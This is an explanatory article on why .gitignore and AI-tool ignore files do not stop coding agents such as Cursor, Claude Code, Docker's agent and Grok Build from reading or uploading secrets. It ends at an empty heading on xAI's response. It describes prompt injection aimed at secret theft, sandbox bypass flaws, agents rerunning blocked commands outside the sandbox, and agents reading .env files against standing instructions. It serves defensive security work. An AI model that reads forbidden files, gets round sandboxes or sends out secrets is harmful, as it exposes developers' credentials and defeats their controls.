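# Why .gitignore and similar files do not keep secrets from AI coding agents

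## Ignore files, secrets and what counts as a security boundary

An ignore file lists path patterns for files that one program should skip. The best known is .gitignore, which belongs to Git, the program that most software projects use to record and share their code. Developers rely on it to keep secrets out of what they share. A secret is a password, API key, token or private key that grants access to whoever holds it. Coding agents are AI models that read and edit files and run commands to finish a programming task. Ignore files generally don't keep secrets from these agents, though many developers expect .gitignore, or a file in the same format made for an AI tool, to do so. The patterns in .gitignore control what Git records, and an agent can open a file without using Git.

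### How Git records a project

A Git project starts as an ordinary folder of files, called the working folder. *Recording Changes to the Repository*, a chapter of Git's handbook, defines tracked files as those in the last snapshot plus any that the developer has newly marked for the next one. All other files in the folder are untracked, and a new file stays untracked until someone adds it to the next snapshot. When the developer commits, Git saves a snapshot of the tracked files. These snapshots make up the commit history, which includes old versions of files that someone has since changed or deleted.

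Git keeps this whole history in a hidden folder inside the project, on the developer's own disk, so looking up last month's version of a file needs no network connection. Almost every action adds to the history, and the introduction to Git's handbook presents the difficulty of erasing anything as an advantage. This helps programmers recover from mistakes, but it also makes a committed password hard to remove.

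Developers share their work by pushing commits to a remote, which Git's *Working with Remotes* defines as a version of the project hosted on the internet or a network. GitHub is the most familiar host. Colleagues fetch new commits from the remote, and newcomers clone the project. By default, cloning copies every version of every file in the project's history, according to Git's handbook.

The .gitignore file affects only the step from untracked to tracked in this sequence. Its purpose, according to Git's reference manual, is "to ensure that certain files not tracked by Git remain untracked". Each line holds a pattern, such as a folder name or the file extension of compiled files, and Git skips matching files when it lists untracked files or adds a folder's contents. Some patterns are part of the project, so everyone who clones it gets them, while others are in a developer's personal settings.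 The patterns have no effect on files that Git already tracks.

The gitignore manual's examples are compiled objects, generated HTML pages and the backup copies that text editors leave behind, and it doesn't mention passwords. A .gitignore file is meant to keep clutter out of a project's version history. A file that matches one of its patterns stays in the same place on the disk, with the same contents and permissions.

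### Why secrets sit in ignored files

Secrets came into this arrangement through a sensible rule that credentials should stay out of the code. In *III. Config*, a chapter of the web application guide The Twelve-Factor App, Adam Wiggins asks developers to move credentials, and everything else that varies between installations of a program, into environment variables. These are named values that a program receives from the system around it when it starts. His test is whether the owners could publish the code at any moment without giving away a credential. He rates a separate configuration file kept out of version control as a huge improvement on keys written into the code, but still weak, because it is easy to check in by mistake.

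Setting environment variables by hand is awkward on a laptop that runs several projects, so developers adopted tools such as dotenv, a small Ruby library with counterparts in other languages, which load the variables from a text file named .env when the program starts. This brings back the kind of file that Wiggins distrusted, and developers usually list it in .gitignore to avoid committing it.

Advice on committing .env files varies. The Ruby dotenv manual recommends ignoring local files such as .env.local, but its answer on whether to commit .env itself is "Maybe". It favors committing a .env file of development settings, provided the credentials in it don't give access to anything confidential. The README for the JavaScript version answers "No" to the same question, with an exception for encrypted files. *Use JavaScript dotenv*, from the cryptocurrency-wallet company MetaMask, tells developers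 to use dotenv so that service addresses and wallet recovery phrases do not end up on GitHub. Anyone who has a recovery phrase controls the wallet, so the contents of these files can themselves be worth stealing.

Live keys get into .env files on development machines, and Martin Paul Eve, writing on the blog eve.gd in April 2026, calls it naive to expect only harmless test credentials there. Smaller services often have no test mode, and imitating them locally takes a lot of time and may miss cases that the real service would produce.

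Listing .env in .gitignore guards against the danger developers had in mind, which is publishing the file by accident. As long as the pattern matches and Git does not already track the file, an ordinary commit leaves it out, so a push does not publish it. However, any program running on the same laptop can still read the file.

### What a coding agent is and what it can read

A coding agent consists of a model, which usually runs on the provider's servers and can only produce text, and a program on the developer's machine. The program sends the model the task, and the model returns a request, such as to open a file or run the tests. The program carries out the request and sends back the result, and this repeats until the task is done. Whatever the agent reads therefore normally goes to the provider, unless an organisation hosts the model on its own machines.

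The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, describes 2026 agents such as Claude Code, Cursor's agent mode and Codex as able to execute shell commands, install packages, edit files, run tests, use the network and push code to remotes. Shell access matters most here because the shell is a text interface for starting almost any program on the machine, which gives an agent many ways to read a file besides its own file-reading tool.

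A coding agent runs under the user account of the developer who starts it. Unless something restricts its access, the agent can open any file the developer can, including the project's .env file and any keys stored elsewhere in the developer's home folder.

Agent programs add their own checks. Anthropic documents several modes for its agent, Claude Code. In Manual mode, the program asks before it edits files, runs most commands, or uses its file tools outside the folder where the session began. It does not ask before running a built-in set of read-only commands, including some that list folders and print file contents. A .env file is normally inside the project folder, so the agent may be able to read it without approval unless the developer has set a rule against it. Auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, instead uses a second model to review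 actions and block those it classifies as unsafe.

Anthropic also says that the folder limit is a permission prompt and that a shell command the developer approves can still write anywhere the developer's account can. OWASP adds that many developers run agents with automatic acceptance switched on, which means few prompts reach a human.

### A test for security boundaries

A security boundary is a restriction that holds even if the restricted program is mistaken or hostile.

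*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight design principles for controlling access to stored information. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They pictured an impenetrable wall around each object, with a guard at its only door. A system that checks only some accesses, or only the programs that choose to be checked, does not meet the requirement.

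Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should deny access unless a rule grants it, because mistakes are then easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants access tends to shut out someone who should have got in, and that person complains, whereas an error in a list of exclusions tends to let someone in and can go unnoticed. In a 2012 review of the principles, Smith gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter. Smith also found that complete mediation had "failed to thrive" as a principle, while others, such as giving each program the fewest privileges it needs, had become standard security practice.

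Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished security from preventing mistakes. Many systems of their day had no real protection but did have features that caught accidents, often well enough that any breach was probably deliberate. Saltzer and Schroeder still thought it wrong to claim that such systems provided any security.

By this standard, .gitignore is a good mistake-prevention feature. It does not mediate access to files, because Git uses the patterns only for its own operations and is not involved when another program opens a file. Its default is also unsafe, since Git can include any file that no pattern matches. OWASP explicitly warns developers not to assume that .gitignore stops AI tools from reading files, because those tools read the disk directly. AI ignore files use the same format and are better suited to the problem because they are meant for a particular AI tool, but they too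 depend on that tool to apply them.

Websites have used a similar list since 1994. A robots.txt file names the parts of a site that crawlers, the programs search engines use to collect pages, should leave alone. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the 2022 text of the standard by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Crawlers may visit any page that no rule mentions, or the whole site if the server reports that it has no robots.txt file. If the file is unreachable because the server is failing, the crawler must at first assume that the whole site is off limits. A crawler that ignores the rules still receives the pages. The file is also public, so anyone can read the paths it lists, including such a crawler. To control access, the standard directs site owners to measures such as HTTP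 authentication, where the server requires credentials before it sends a page.

File permissions in an operating system pass the test. On Linux and similar systems, every file has an owner and a short code that determines who may read or change it. A program can open a file only by asking the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks the code against the account the program runs under. Anthropic uses this protection for Claude Code's own API keys and tokens. On Linux, Claude Code stores them in a file with mode 0600, which lets the owner read and write the file but blocks other ordinary accounts from doing either. The kernel refuses access to any program running under one of those accounts, whatever instructions the program was given.

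This boundary separates one account from another, which is a problem because the agent normally runs under the developer's account. Saltzer and Schroeder advised anyone checking whether a user can access a file to check also whether that user can change the file's access rules. A developer can loosen the permissions on their own files, and so can an agent running under the same account. The agent can also edit .gitignore, which is an ordinary text file in the project.

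One of Eve's colleagues still proposed using file permissions to restrict Claude. Eve objected that the application needs the .env file to run, and that moving the agent to a separate account would severely restrict what a programmer could do with it. A sandbox applies the same kind of check to the agent alone, using the operating system or a virtual machine to limit its access to files and the network.

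A program can fail to cooperate without any malice. Another of Eve's colleagues was using Claude through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The project's AGENTS.md file, where developers leave standing instructions for agents, included the colleague's instruction not to read .env, but Claude read it anyway. One such case is enough to show that a written instruction fails the test. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because it is a single second-hand report with no log of what led up to the read.

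### How a secret does harm once an agent has read it

Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing that data. File permissions do not provide confinement. Once the kernel has let a program read a file, the permission does not restrict where the contents go next. With a coding agent, those contents can cause damage in three ways.

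The provider may receive and keep the secret even without an error or an attacker, because the agent works by sending file contents to the model. How long a copy lasts depends on the provider and the product. Remote Control, for example, lets a developer steer a local session from a web page. Anthropic states that it stores the transcript on its servers while the session is connected. Eve adds that the provider could train a later model on the text and a stranger could then extract the key from that model, but gives no example of this happening. The more immediate concern is that a working key now exists somewhere its owner does not control. The remedy is to rotate the secret, which means replacing it and revoking the old one.

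The agent may also write the secret somewhere public. It might copy a key from .env into a source file to get a failing test to pass, or quote it in a log, a commit message or a pull request description. OWASP warns that agents may pass credentials to outside tools without awareness of how sensitive they are. .gitignore can't keep a copied key out of a commit, because its patterns match file names, not file contents. Once the key is in a tracked file, it goes into the next commit with the rest of the code, and an agent that can push may publish it before anyone has reviewed the change.

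The remaining danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text in a file or web page that an agent wrongly treats as instructions. This works because the model receives the developer's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts it should obey. OWASP's list of places where such text can hide includes much of what programmers read daily, such as bug reports, review comments, README files, error messages, release notes and web pages. The agent already has access to the developer's machine, so an attacker who can write to any of these places can try to make it pass on a secret it has read or can read, without needing an account on that machine.

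The theft succeeds only if the agent can reach the secret, take in the attacker's text and send something out. Anthropic's safeguards mostly limit what the agent can send out. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most network requests. A developer can also forbid particular commands, but such a rule matches a command only as written. Anthropic points to its sandbox for enforcement that does not depend on the wording. It says that these measures reduce the risk significantly but that no system is completely immune.

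## Why ignore files do not control what an agent reads

Suppose a project folder contains a .env file with a live key, and the developer has listed the file in both .gitignore and their coding agent's AI ignore file. There are at least seven read routes, or paths by which the file's contents could reach the model or its provider, and they do not all use the same software. An ignore pattern affects a route only if the software that opens the file on that route checks the pattern.

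### Read routes inside the agent program

An agent new to a project usually begins by listing folders and searching the code. The agent program supplies tools for both, and .gitignore often applies to them to keep compiled files out of the results. Docker makes an agent program with an AI ignore file called .agentsignore. According to Docker's *Ignoring files*, the program's listing and search tools always leave out anything .agentsignore matches, and they leave out anything .gitignore matches unless the user switches that filter off.

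Hiding a file's name protects little when most projects use the same name for it. Search results matter more because they contain the matching lines. In February 2026, a Cursor user reported in the forum thread *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool* that Cursor's read tool blocked a file listed in .cursorignore, Cursor's AI ignore file, but its search tool returned lines from the same file. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug. In June, a staff member named Colin told another user in *Documentation feedback* that the built-in tools for reading, editing, searching and listing always check .cursorignore.

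The read tool opens a file and passes its text to the model. In several products, .gitignore has had no effect on this tool. Docker treats .gitignore as a display filter, so its read tool can still open a file that the listing leaves out. Docker considers this reasonable for build output. An AI ignore file does restrict the read tool. Docker's file tools refuse to read, write or edit anything that .agentsignore matches. They check which file a path leads to before applying the rule, so writing the path differently does not get around it.

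A coding tool may have several components that open files, and its makers have to build the ignore-file check into each one. In March 2026 Cursor confirmed a bug that a user had reported in *Cursor doesn't respect ignoring CLAUDE.md file* (2026). The file tools applied .cursorignore, but the component that loads standing instructions still put an ignored instruction file into the model's context.

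Some editors also build a search index so that the agent can find code quickly or by its meaning. .gitignore has more effect on this route than on any other. According to Cursor's *安全*, the Chinese edition of its security page, Cursor scans the open folder and skips everything that .gitignore or .cursorignore lists. It checks for changes every ten minutes and uploads the changed files. Cursor's servers split these files into pieces and store a numerical representation of each piece.

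Cursor has since reorganised this feature. *Cursor Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' outside log of changes to Cursor's documentation, recorded on 29 August that the documentation no longer described Cursor as indexing the codebase. In *Index Repositories for Instant Grep*, a forum thread from August to October, a user described the change as a move from an index on Cursor's servers to a local one. Cursor's staff explained that the new index contains only files visible to Git, so a gitignored .env file stays out of it. Users in the thread complained that they could not get the index to include some gitignored files they wanted the agent to find.

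Open editor tabs are easier to overlook. A developer who opens .env to change one setting may send its contents to the provider without asking the agent anything. Cursor explains on its security page that requests to its models usually include context such as recently viewed files, and that Tab, its autocomplete feature, sends a request at every keystroke. In 2024, a request could include a recently viewed file even if .cursorignore listed it, according to a warning on Cursor's security page at the time, which a user quoted in the forum thread *CRITICAL*.

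Cursor's staff say in *Excluding files from AI* that Cursor does not automatically include ignored files in what it sends, even if they are open in the editor. But it does send any text from those files that a developer pastes into the chat, or selects and asks about. No ignore file can prevent this, because the developer has chosen to send the text.

### Read routes outside the agent program

A shell command starts another program, which can open .env with the developer's permissions and print its contents for the model. Neither .gitignore nor an AI ignore file normally prevents this. Docker explains that the shell "runs commands the toolset never inspects". Cursor's help page *Ignore files* similarly warns that terminal commands "run outside of Cursor's file access controls".

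An agent can see a secret without opening the file that holds it, because it also reads the output of the programs and tests it runs. Agents run the application they are working on, and that application is supposed to read .env. If a failing test prints its settings, or a server logs its database address and password at startup, the secret reaches the model in the output. An ignore pattern can't prevent this because it matches only file paths, not the text a program prints.

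Language servers, the helper programs that analyse code for an editor, can also give an agent information from ignored files. Docker lists its language-server tools among those that access the disk directly, so .agentsignore does not control them. GitHub warns that its assistant, Copilot, may use information from an excluded file if the editor supplies it indirectly, such as variable types, the descriptions shown when a programmer hovers over a name, and build settings. Build settings sometimes contain passwords, though variable types are unlikely to.

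Tool servers are separate programs that give an agent extra abilities, such as querying a database or controlling a browser. Most connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool server that can read the project folder applies its own rules, if it has any. Cursor warns that MCP tools may be able to read ignored files, just as terminal commands can. Some agents can also upload a whole repository, including old versions of files.

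### Cursor: .gitignore and .cursorignore

Cursor has made conflicting statements about how it treats .gitignore. Its help page says that Cursor respects .gitignore automatically and that files Git ignores "are also excluded from AI context". In March 2026, a user reported in *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore* (2026) that autocomplete and the agent both had the contents of a gitignored .env file, and that the agent had not used the terminal. Cursor's staff first called this a known issue. Later in the thread, they said it was expected because .gitignore and Cursor's built-in ignore list, which includes .env files, applied only to indexing. Adding .env to .cursorignore solved the user's problem.

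Two months later, *Security Issue* (FrankieSimon, 2026) described a test closer to ordinary work. FrankieSimon's .gitignore listed a file that contained a fake secret. Without mentioning the file, FrankieSimon asked Cursor for a small program that needed an API key. According to the report, nothing stopped Cursor from reading the file and printing its contents. Colin replied that Cursor could make the documentation clearer.

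Tech Dev Notes recorded in August that Cursor's documentation no longer described its built-in ignore list as applying only to indexing. It is unclear from the log whether the product changed or only the wording. For developers who want Cursor's read tool to refuse a .env file, .cursorignore is a safer choice than the built-in list, because Cursor's staff describe it as the intended tool for that purpose.

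Even for .cursorignore, Cursor promises only its best effort to keep the listed files out of requests. ManfredKellermann asked whether this meant there was no guarantee, which would have ruled the editor out for his company. Cursor's staff confirmed that it did. They called the wording "legally conservative" and said the feature was fairly robust in practice, except for terminal commands.

iO Digital's *Make your AI coding assistant faster and safer with ".cursorignore" file*, a guide for web developers, describes .cursorignore in stronger terms, as protection for "your context window and your secrets". A reader could easily take that as a guarantee.

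### What Cursor's sandbox changed

Cursor 2.0 introduced a sandbox for terminal commands. Its announcement, *Agent Sandboxing*, lists files matched by .cursorignore among the things that sandboxed commands cannot access, but the main documentation still warned that terminal commands could read them. A user named Simon, who was evaluating the sandbox for his company, noticed the contradiction and raised it in *Documentation feedback*. He preferred the behavior he had observed to the documented behavior, but a company can't easily base a security approval on a forum post.

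Colin answered that both statements were true, but of different commands. A command run inside the sandbox cannot open a file listed in .cursorignore. macOS blocks the request, while on Linux the sandbox covers the file with a substitute that nobody has permission to read. A command run outside the sandbox can still open the file.

With the sandbox, the operating system enforces .cursorignore, which previously depended on Cursor's own tools. Sandboxed commands also can't edit the file, which Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists as write-protected.

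How much the sandbox protects depends on which commands run inside it. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes three settings. Run Everything has no sandbox and runs every command without approval. In Allowlist mode, sandboxing is optional. In May 2026, Cursor's *Terminal* stated that commands on the developer's approved list skipped the sandbox restrictions. Auto-review, the recommended default since 29 May 2026, sandboxes shell commands when it can. If a command needs something the sandbox forbids, such as full network access, a second, smaller model decides whether it may run outside. Cursor acknowledges that this classifier can make mistakes.

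After a permission error inside the sandbox, the agent can also try again outside it, and the classifier reviews that attempt. On macOS, according to Cursor, the restrictions cover every program that a sandboxed command starts. An application under test therefore can't read an ignored .env file, and a test that needs a secret from that file will probably fail. The agent then has an ordinary reason to run the test outside the sandbox, where the application can read the file and its output may contain the secret.

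The classifier runs on Cursor's servers, but it can also read and search files on the developer's machine to judge a command, for example to inspect a script. *Run Modes* does not specify whether .cursorignore limits those reads.

The sandbox applies only to shell commands, so it does not restrict tool servers. According to the August log from Tech Dev Notes, Cursor's enterprise documentation now warns that terminal commands and MCP tools can still read ignored files.

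The sandbox also applies .cursorignore only if the project is in a Git repository. Cursor's staff confirmed this in July 2026 in *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository* and explained that it was a performance safeguard, because without a repository to mark where the project ends, the sandbox might have to search an entire home folder for matching files. Cursor's built-in tools check the list in any folder, but a sandboxed command in a folder without Git can read the ignored file, and the developer sees no error message. The user who reported this proposed that the sandbox should refuse to start in that situation, which would follow Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

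Sandboxing can also be slow in large projects. Simon reported waits of up to several minutes before a trivial sandboxed command started. In a test project with several hundred thousand empty files, the same command took between 15 seconds and almost a minute, with no clear connection to the wildcard pattern in .cursorignore that he had first suspected. Developers who wait that long for every command are likely to look for ways to run commands outside the sandbox.

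Cursor has also fixed a flaw (CVE-2025-64110) that could let an agent read files .cursorignore should have protected. In *Sandbox .cursorignore bypass*, Cursor's staff confirmed a gap in the sandbox's coverage and advised a user to treat .cursorignore and the sandbox together as "a strong guardrail rather than a hard boundary".

### Claude Code and the .claudeignore file

In January 2026 the technology news site The Register tested whether an ignore file would keep Claude Code from reading a .env file (*Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets*, 2026). Its journalists first asked Claude how to block access to the file. Claude recommended listing it in a .claudeignore file and assured them that Claude Code would refuse to read anything listed there.

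When testers asked Claude Code version 2.1.12 to read a .env file of sample secrets, it did so even though they had listed the file in .claudeignore, as advised. Listing the file in .gitignore did not help either. In that case, Claude printed the secrets and added a reminder to make sure that .gitignore listed the .env file.

Claude Code has a setting for respecting .gitignore, which was on by default. As its name indicates, the setting applies to the file picker, a menu for choosing files.

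Others besides Claude have treated .claudeignore as a working feature. *Crate llmignore*, the manual for a programming library that reads AI ignore files, lists it among 13 known formats. A format can evidently spread among developers, and reach a model through their writing, even if the product it is named after doesn't apply it.

A deny rule, a Claude Code setting that refuses certain tool calls, worked where the ignore files had failed. When The Register added one as Anthropic's documentation described, Claude reported that the permission settings blocked the file. The Register also noted problems raised by other users, including confusing file path syntax and a complaint that deny rules did not stop Claude Code from loading files into memory. Anthropic did not respond to The Register's request for comment.

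The test showed that Claude Code 2.1.12 did not enforce either ignore file, though later versions could differ. Users had been reporting the same behavior since at least November 2025. The test was small and the journalists asked for the file outright, so it can't be used to estimate how often Claude opens a .env file on its own initiative.

By default, Anthropic's sandbox does not stop shell commands from reading a project's .env file. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can read the entire computer except certain denied directories, and they can read and write files in the current project folder. A developer has to add a restriction to block access to the .env file.

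A written instruction, like the one in AGENTS.md that did not work for Eve's colleague, offers even less protection than an ignore file. Eve and his colleagues had also tried the instruction in CLAUDE.md, the equivalent file for Claude. The model may follow such an instruction, but the agent program does not check file requests against it, so if the model requests the file anyway, the program opens it.

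### Docker's .agentsignore

Docker advises developers to use .gitignore for noise and its own .agentsignore for secrets, but warns on the same page that .agentsignore "is not a sandbox". An agent with shell access can still print an ignored file. For "a real boundary", Docker recommends restricting the shell or running the agent in sandbox mode.

The file tools apply .agentsignore as soon as it exists, with no setting to switch on, even in folders without Git. If the developer starts the agent in a subfolder, the program searches upward through the parent folders for the nearest .agentsignore. The tools also hide .agentsignore itself once it contains a working pattern, so they don't show the agent a list of where secrets are.

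Docker also turns the patterns into deny rules automatically, but calls these rules best-effort. They check the path exactly as the model wrote it, so they can miss a file when the model uses another valid path to it. The file tools' check identifies the actual file before applying the patterns, and Docker describes this check as what enforces the restriction.

### GitHub Copilot's content exclusion

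For this purpose, GitHub uses content exclusion, a policy that administrators set for a repository, an organisation or an enterprise, instead of an ignore file. When a developer works on a project, the editor extension sends the project's address to GitHub and receives the policy that applies. Neither the developer nor an agent on the developer's machine can change the policy by editing a text file, which is an advantage over a file in the project folder.

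The content exclusion policy originally covered Copilot's older functions but not its agents. Copilot offers no inline suggestions in an excluded file and does not use that file for suggestions elsewhere, chat answers or code review. In documentation from before September 2026, however, GitHub states that Copilot's Edit and Agent modes in Visual Studio Code and other editors do not support content exclusion. Copilot has the most freedom in those modes because it changes files itself.

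On 2 September 2026 GitHub extended the policy to two agent products, the Copilot app and the command-line agent Copilot CLI. According to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*, they no longer use excluded files as context. Older descriptions of Copilot CLI as entirely outside the policy are out of date.

Content exclusion still appears to have gaps. Only customers on the Business and Enterprise plans get it, so developers on individual plans have no exclusion policy. The September announcement mentions the app and the command-line agent, but not Agent mode in editors or Copilot's coding agent, which works on GitHub's servers. A note proposed for GitHub's documentation lists both as not supporting content exclusion. GitHub may have extended the policy to them since then, but the announcement is not evidence of that.

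GitHub also says that the policy does not cover files reached through symbolic links, which are disk entries that point to another file, or files in repositories on remote file systems. In its announcement, GitHub promises that Copilot will not use excluded files as context, but it does not explain what happens when a shell command or a test prints the contents of one. An administrator would need to know that before relying on the policy to protect a key.

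### Gemini CLI, Codex and Junie

Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, has its own AI ignore file, .geminiignore. *Most AI Coding Tools Fail Basic File Exclusion Tests, Report Finds*, an article on aiproductivity.ai, summarises tests of seven tools by the open-source project aiignore-cli. In those tests, Gemini CLI did not apply patterns that exempt a file from exclusion, and its listing tool disregarded the exclusion rules in certain modes. The first fault is presumably less serious for secrets, since it would leave a harmless file hidden. The second could reveal that a file exists, but not what it contains. These findings are second-hand, and Google may have fixed the faults.

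In the same tests, nearly every agent would print an excluded file through the terminal after its read tool had refused it. Claude Code was the exception because its deny patterns blocked both the read tool and common commands for printing files. In The Register's test, however, Claude Code enforced a deny rule but neither of the ignore files.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies on sandbox modes and approval settings. According to OpenAI, Codex can inspect files in read-only mode but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit the project and run routine commands. Both modes limit what Codex can change but let it read files, and neither, as OpenAI describes them, gives a project's .env file special protection.

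Junie, an agent from the software company JetBrains, requests explicit approval before it views or edits a file listed in .aiignore, according to JetBrains' *aiignore*. This suits a developer who occasionally wants the agent to work on such a file, but the protection depends on the developer reading each request before approving it.

Each of these files works only for the tools that support it, which is a problem for teams that use more than one. *Agent Ignore Files*, the site of a personal project that proposes one common format, gives the example of developers who use both Cursor and Claude Code on the same project. They have listed .env in .cursorignore, so Cursor's tools do not access .env, but Claude Code does not read .cursorignore and the secrets remain exposed to it. A shared format would save work and prevent that oversight, though each tool would still have to enforce the list for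 every method it uses to read files.

### Protection against accidental reads

Despite these limits, there is a good case for using AI ignore files. Agents mostly read secrets during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. An agent that needs an address or a key searches the project, finds a file likely to contain it and opens the file. In FrankieSimon's test, Cursor was asked only to write a small program, and the obvious next step was to look for the key the program needed. An entry in .cursorignore blocks that step, as the user who reported the .env problem in March found. It also keeps the file out of autocomplete, which .gitignore did not do at the time.

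Docker recommends its ignore file as "a strong default" that keeps sensitive files out of the agent's view, but not as protection against an agent that is actively trying to reach them. The file is still worth having because it prevents a common mistake. It takes a minute to write, and it also keeps large generated files from taking up the model's limited context.

Ignore files offer the least protection when the agent needs a secret to finish its task. If the task requires the database password and the read tool refuses to open the file containing it, the agent can still try to read the file through the shell. Cursor's staff acknowledged this in *cursorignore ignored for command prompt functions*, saying that ideally the model would not even try to read an ignored file through the terminal. They advised requiring approval for every command. Cursor retired the setting for that, Ask Every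 Time, in May 2026, but developers can get the same behavior by using Allowlist mode with an empty list of approved commands.

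## Secrets that stay in commit history

An AI ignore file can stop a coding agent's own tools from reading the .env file in the working folder. But if anyone has ever committed that file, the repository's history also contains an older copy, and no ignore pattern removes it.

### How Git stores old versions

When a developer commits a file, Git saves the contents as an object called a blob. Git finds the blob by its hash, a long identifier computed from the contents. Git stores file names separately, in objects called trees, which its handbook compares to folders in a file system. Each entry in a tree gives a name and points to the blob with that file's contents, or to another tree for a subfolder. A commit points to the tree for the whole project at that moment and to the commit before it.

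This saves space because a new snapshot can reuse the blobs Git already has for unchanged files. It also means that deleting a file doesn't erase it. DeployHQ's *Removing large files from Git history* explains that when a developer deletes a file and commits the deletion, Git writes a new tree without that file. The earlier commit's tree still points to the old blob, so anyone with a copy of the repository can retrieve it.

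Adding a pattern to .gitignore changes even less, since it leaves all the existing blobs, trees and commits as they are.

### A key committed on Monday

Suppose a developer commits a .env file containing a live payment key on Monday and pushes it to a public project on GitHub. That evening a colleague forks the project, creating a separate copy under the colleague's account. On Tuesday the developer deletes the file, commits the deletion and pushes it. On Wednesday the developer adds .env to .gitignore and pushes that change. The project's GitHub page no longer lists a .env file.

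By Wednesday evening, the key is still in all four places where someone might look for it:

| Place | Current files | Stored history |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's working folder | No .env file | Monday's commit, with the key, in Git's hidden folder |
| Project on GitHub | No .env file | Monday's commit, with the key |
| Fresh clone made on Wednesday | No .env file | Monday's commit, with the key |
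| Colleague's fork, not updated since Monday | The .env file, with the key | Monday's commit, with the key |

Wednesday's rule came two days too late to keep the first .env file out of the commit history, but it is still useful. The application needs its key, so the developer will soon create a new .env file, and the rule will keep that one out of ordinary commits.

A coding agent that starts work in the fresh clone finds no .env file, but the key is still on the disk. An agent with shell access can use Git to look at earlier versions, as programmers often do to find when a bug appeared. An AI ignore pattern for .env is unlikely to help, because Git keeps the old contents in its own folder, where no file is named .env. Blocking that whole folder would stop the agent from using Git.

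ironPeak, which published a small scan of public GitHub repositories, found sensitive information in the history of roughly 2.4% of those with settings folders for AI coding tools. The scan checked only those folders, so it would have missed a .env file elsewhere in the project. A project's history also includes its latest commit, which means that the figure mixes deleted secrets with ones still on display.

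### What Grok Build uploaded

Old secrets can also leave a developer's machine without the agent looking at the commit history. In July 2026, a researcher who publishes as cereblab found that Grok Build, a command-line coding agent, was uploading whole repositories to its maker, xAI, a part of SpaceX also known as SpaceXAI. SpaceX later gave the name Grok Build to Cursor as well, which was not involved in the incident.

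cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, recorded the traffic between version 0.2.93 and xAI's servers, using an ordinary consumer account and fake secrets. The program sent data by two separate channels. One carried the exchange with the model, including any file the agent read. When it read a tracked .env file, the fake key and password went to xAI unredacted. The program also put a copy in an archive of the session and uploaded that for storage.

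Coding agents normally send the model the files they read, but the storage channel unexpectedly also carried files that the agent had not read. To test this, cereblab planted a canary file, a file with a unique marker that would be easy to recognise in the traffic, and told the agent to answer "OK" without opening any files. Grok Build still uploaded the repository as a Git bundle, a single file that packs a repository together with its history. cereblab unpacked the captured bundle and found the canary file with its marker intact, the rest of the project's 47 files and all four of its commits. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

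The evidence suggests that the upload came from the agent program and not from the model disobeying its instructions. In a similar run, the marker from an unread file appeared nowhere in the traffic to the model. A written instruction not to read .env therefore has no effect on an upload that the program starts by itself.

The largest test used a 12 GB repository of random files that the agent never read. The storage channel carried 5.10 GiB, in 73 pieces of about 75 MB and a few smaller ones, which was nearly 28,000 times the roughly 192 KB exchanged with the model. xAI's servers accepted every piece, and the uploads continued after the account had used up its free allowance and the model had stopped responding. cereblab stopped recording while data was still flowing, so 5.10 GiB is a minimum, but the test doesn't show that all 12 GB would have been uploaded.

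cereblab turned off the "Improve the model" setting before one of the bundle captures, but xAI's server still reported to the program that uploads were enabled. The setting controlled whether xAI could use the data for training, not whether the data left the machine. According to TNW's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud*, xAI had marketed the tool with the claim that "nothing from your codebase transmitted to xAI servers during a session".

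### What the analysis did not show

cereblab listed several things that the captures did not prove. They show that xAI received and stored the data, but not that it trained a model on it. The claim that xAI had not told users about the uploads rests on the installation script and quick-start material, and other documentation may have mentioned them. The fake secrets also didn't have the format of real keys, so the program might have had a filter for real ones that the test did not trigger.

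Nor did cereblab test what happened to a file listed in .gitignore. But a Git bundle contains commits and the files they point to, so it cannot include a file that nobody has committed. The Hacker News also reported that ignored files stayed out if no one had ever committed them. A developer who had ignored .env from the first day and never overridden the rule would not have exposed it through the bundle. The developer in the example would have exposed Monday's key, despite deleting the file on Tuesday and ignoring it on Wednesday.

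The protection did not necessarily extend to the program's other uploads. If the agent read an ignored .env file during a task, the contents would presumably have reached xAI with the rest of the exchange, as those of the tracked file did. Some uploads may also not have been Git bundles. A commenter under cereblab's analysis found 339 log entries on a second machine for queued uploads of project folder archives, and in one session the folder was someone's entire home directory. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes a user who reported that Grok Build had uploaded their SSH keys (which give access to other computers), password manager database and personal documents. Most people's home folders are not Git repositories, so there would normally be no commit or bundle for .gitignore to keep files out of. These are users' reports, though, and a log entry for a queued upload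 doesn't prove that the upload finished.

### Comparison with other agents

The same researcher ran similar tests on other agents. According to The Hacker News, Claude Code and Codex sent no repository bundle. Gemini sent none while idle, but it reached a usage limit before finishing a realistic task, so that comparison is incomplete.

A further test in October found no automatic repository upload in Gemini CLI either. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Build Uploaded Repos on a No-Read Prompt* (2026), an article from a machine-run news site, covers three runs each of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. None of the nine runs sent a planted marker or a bundle. The site used one machine, default settings and a single prompt that told the agent to read nothing. The result suggests that these versions, unlike Grok Build, did not upload whole repositories automatically. It doesn't show what they would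 send during a long working session, when they open many files and may consult the commit history.

### xAI's response

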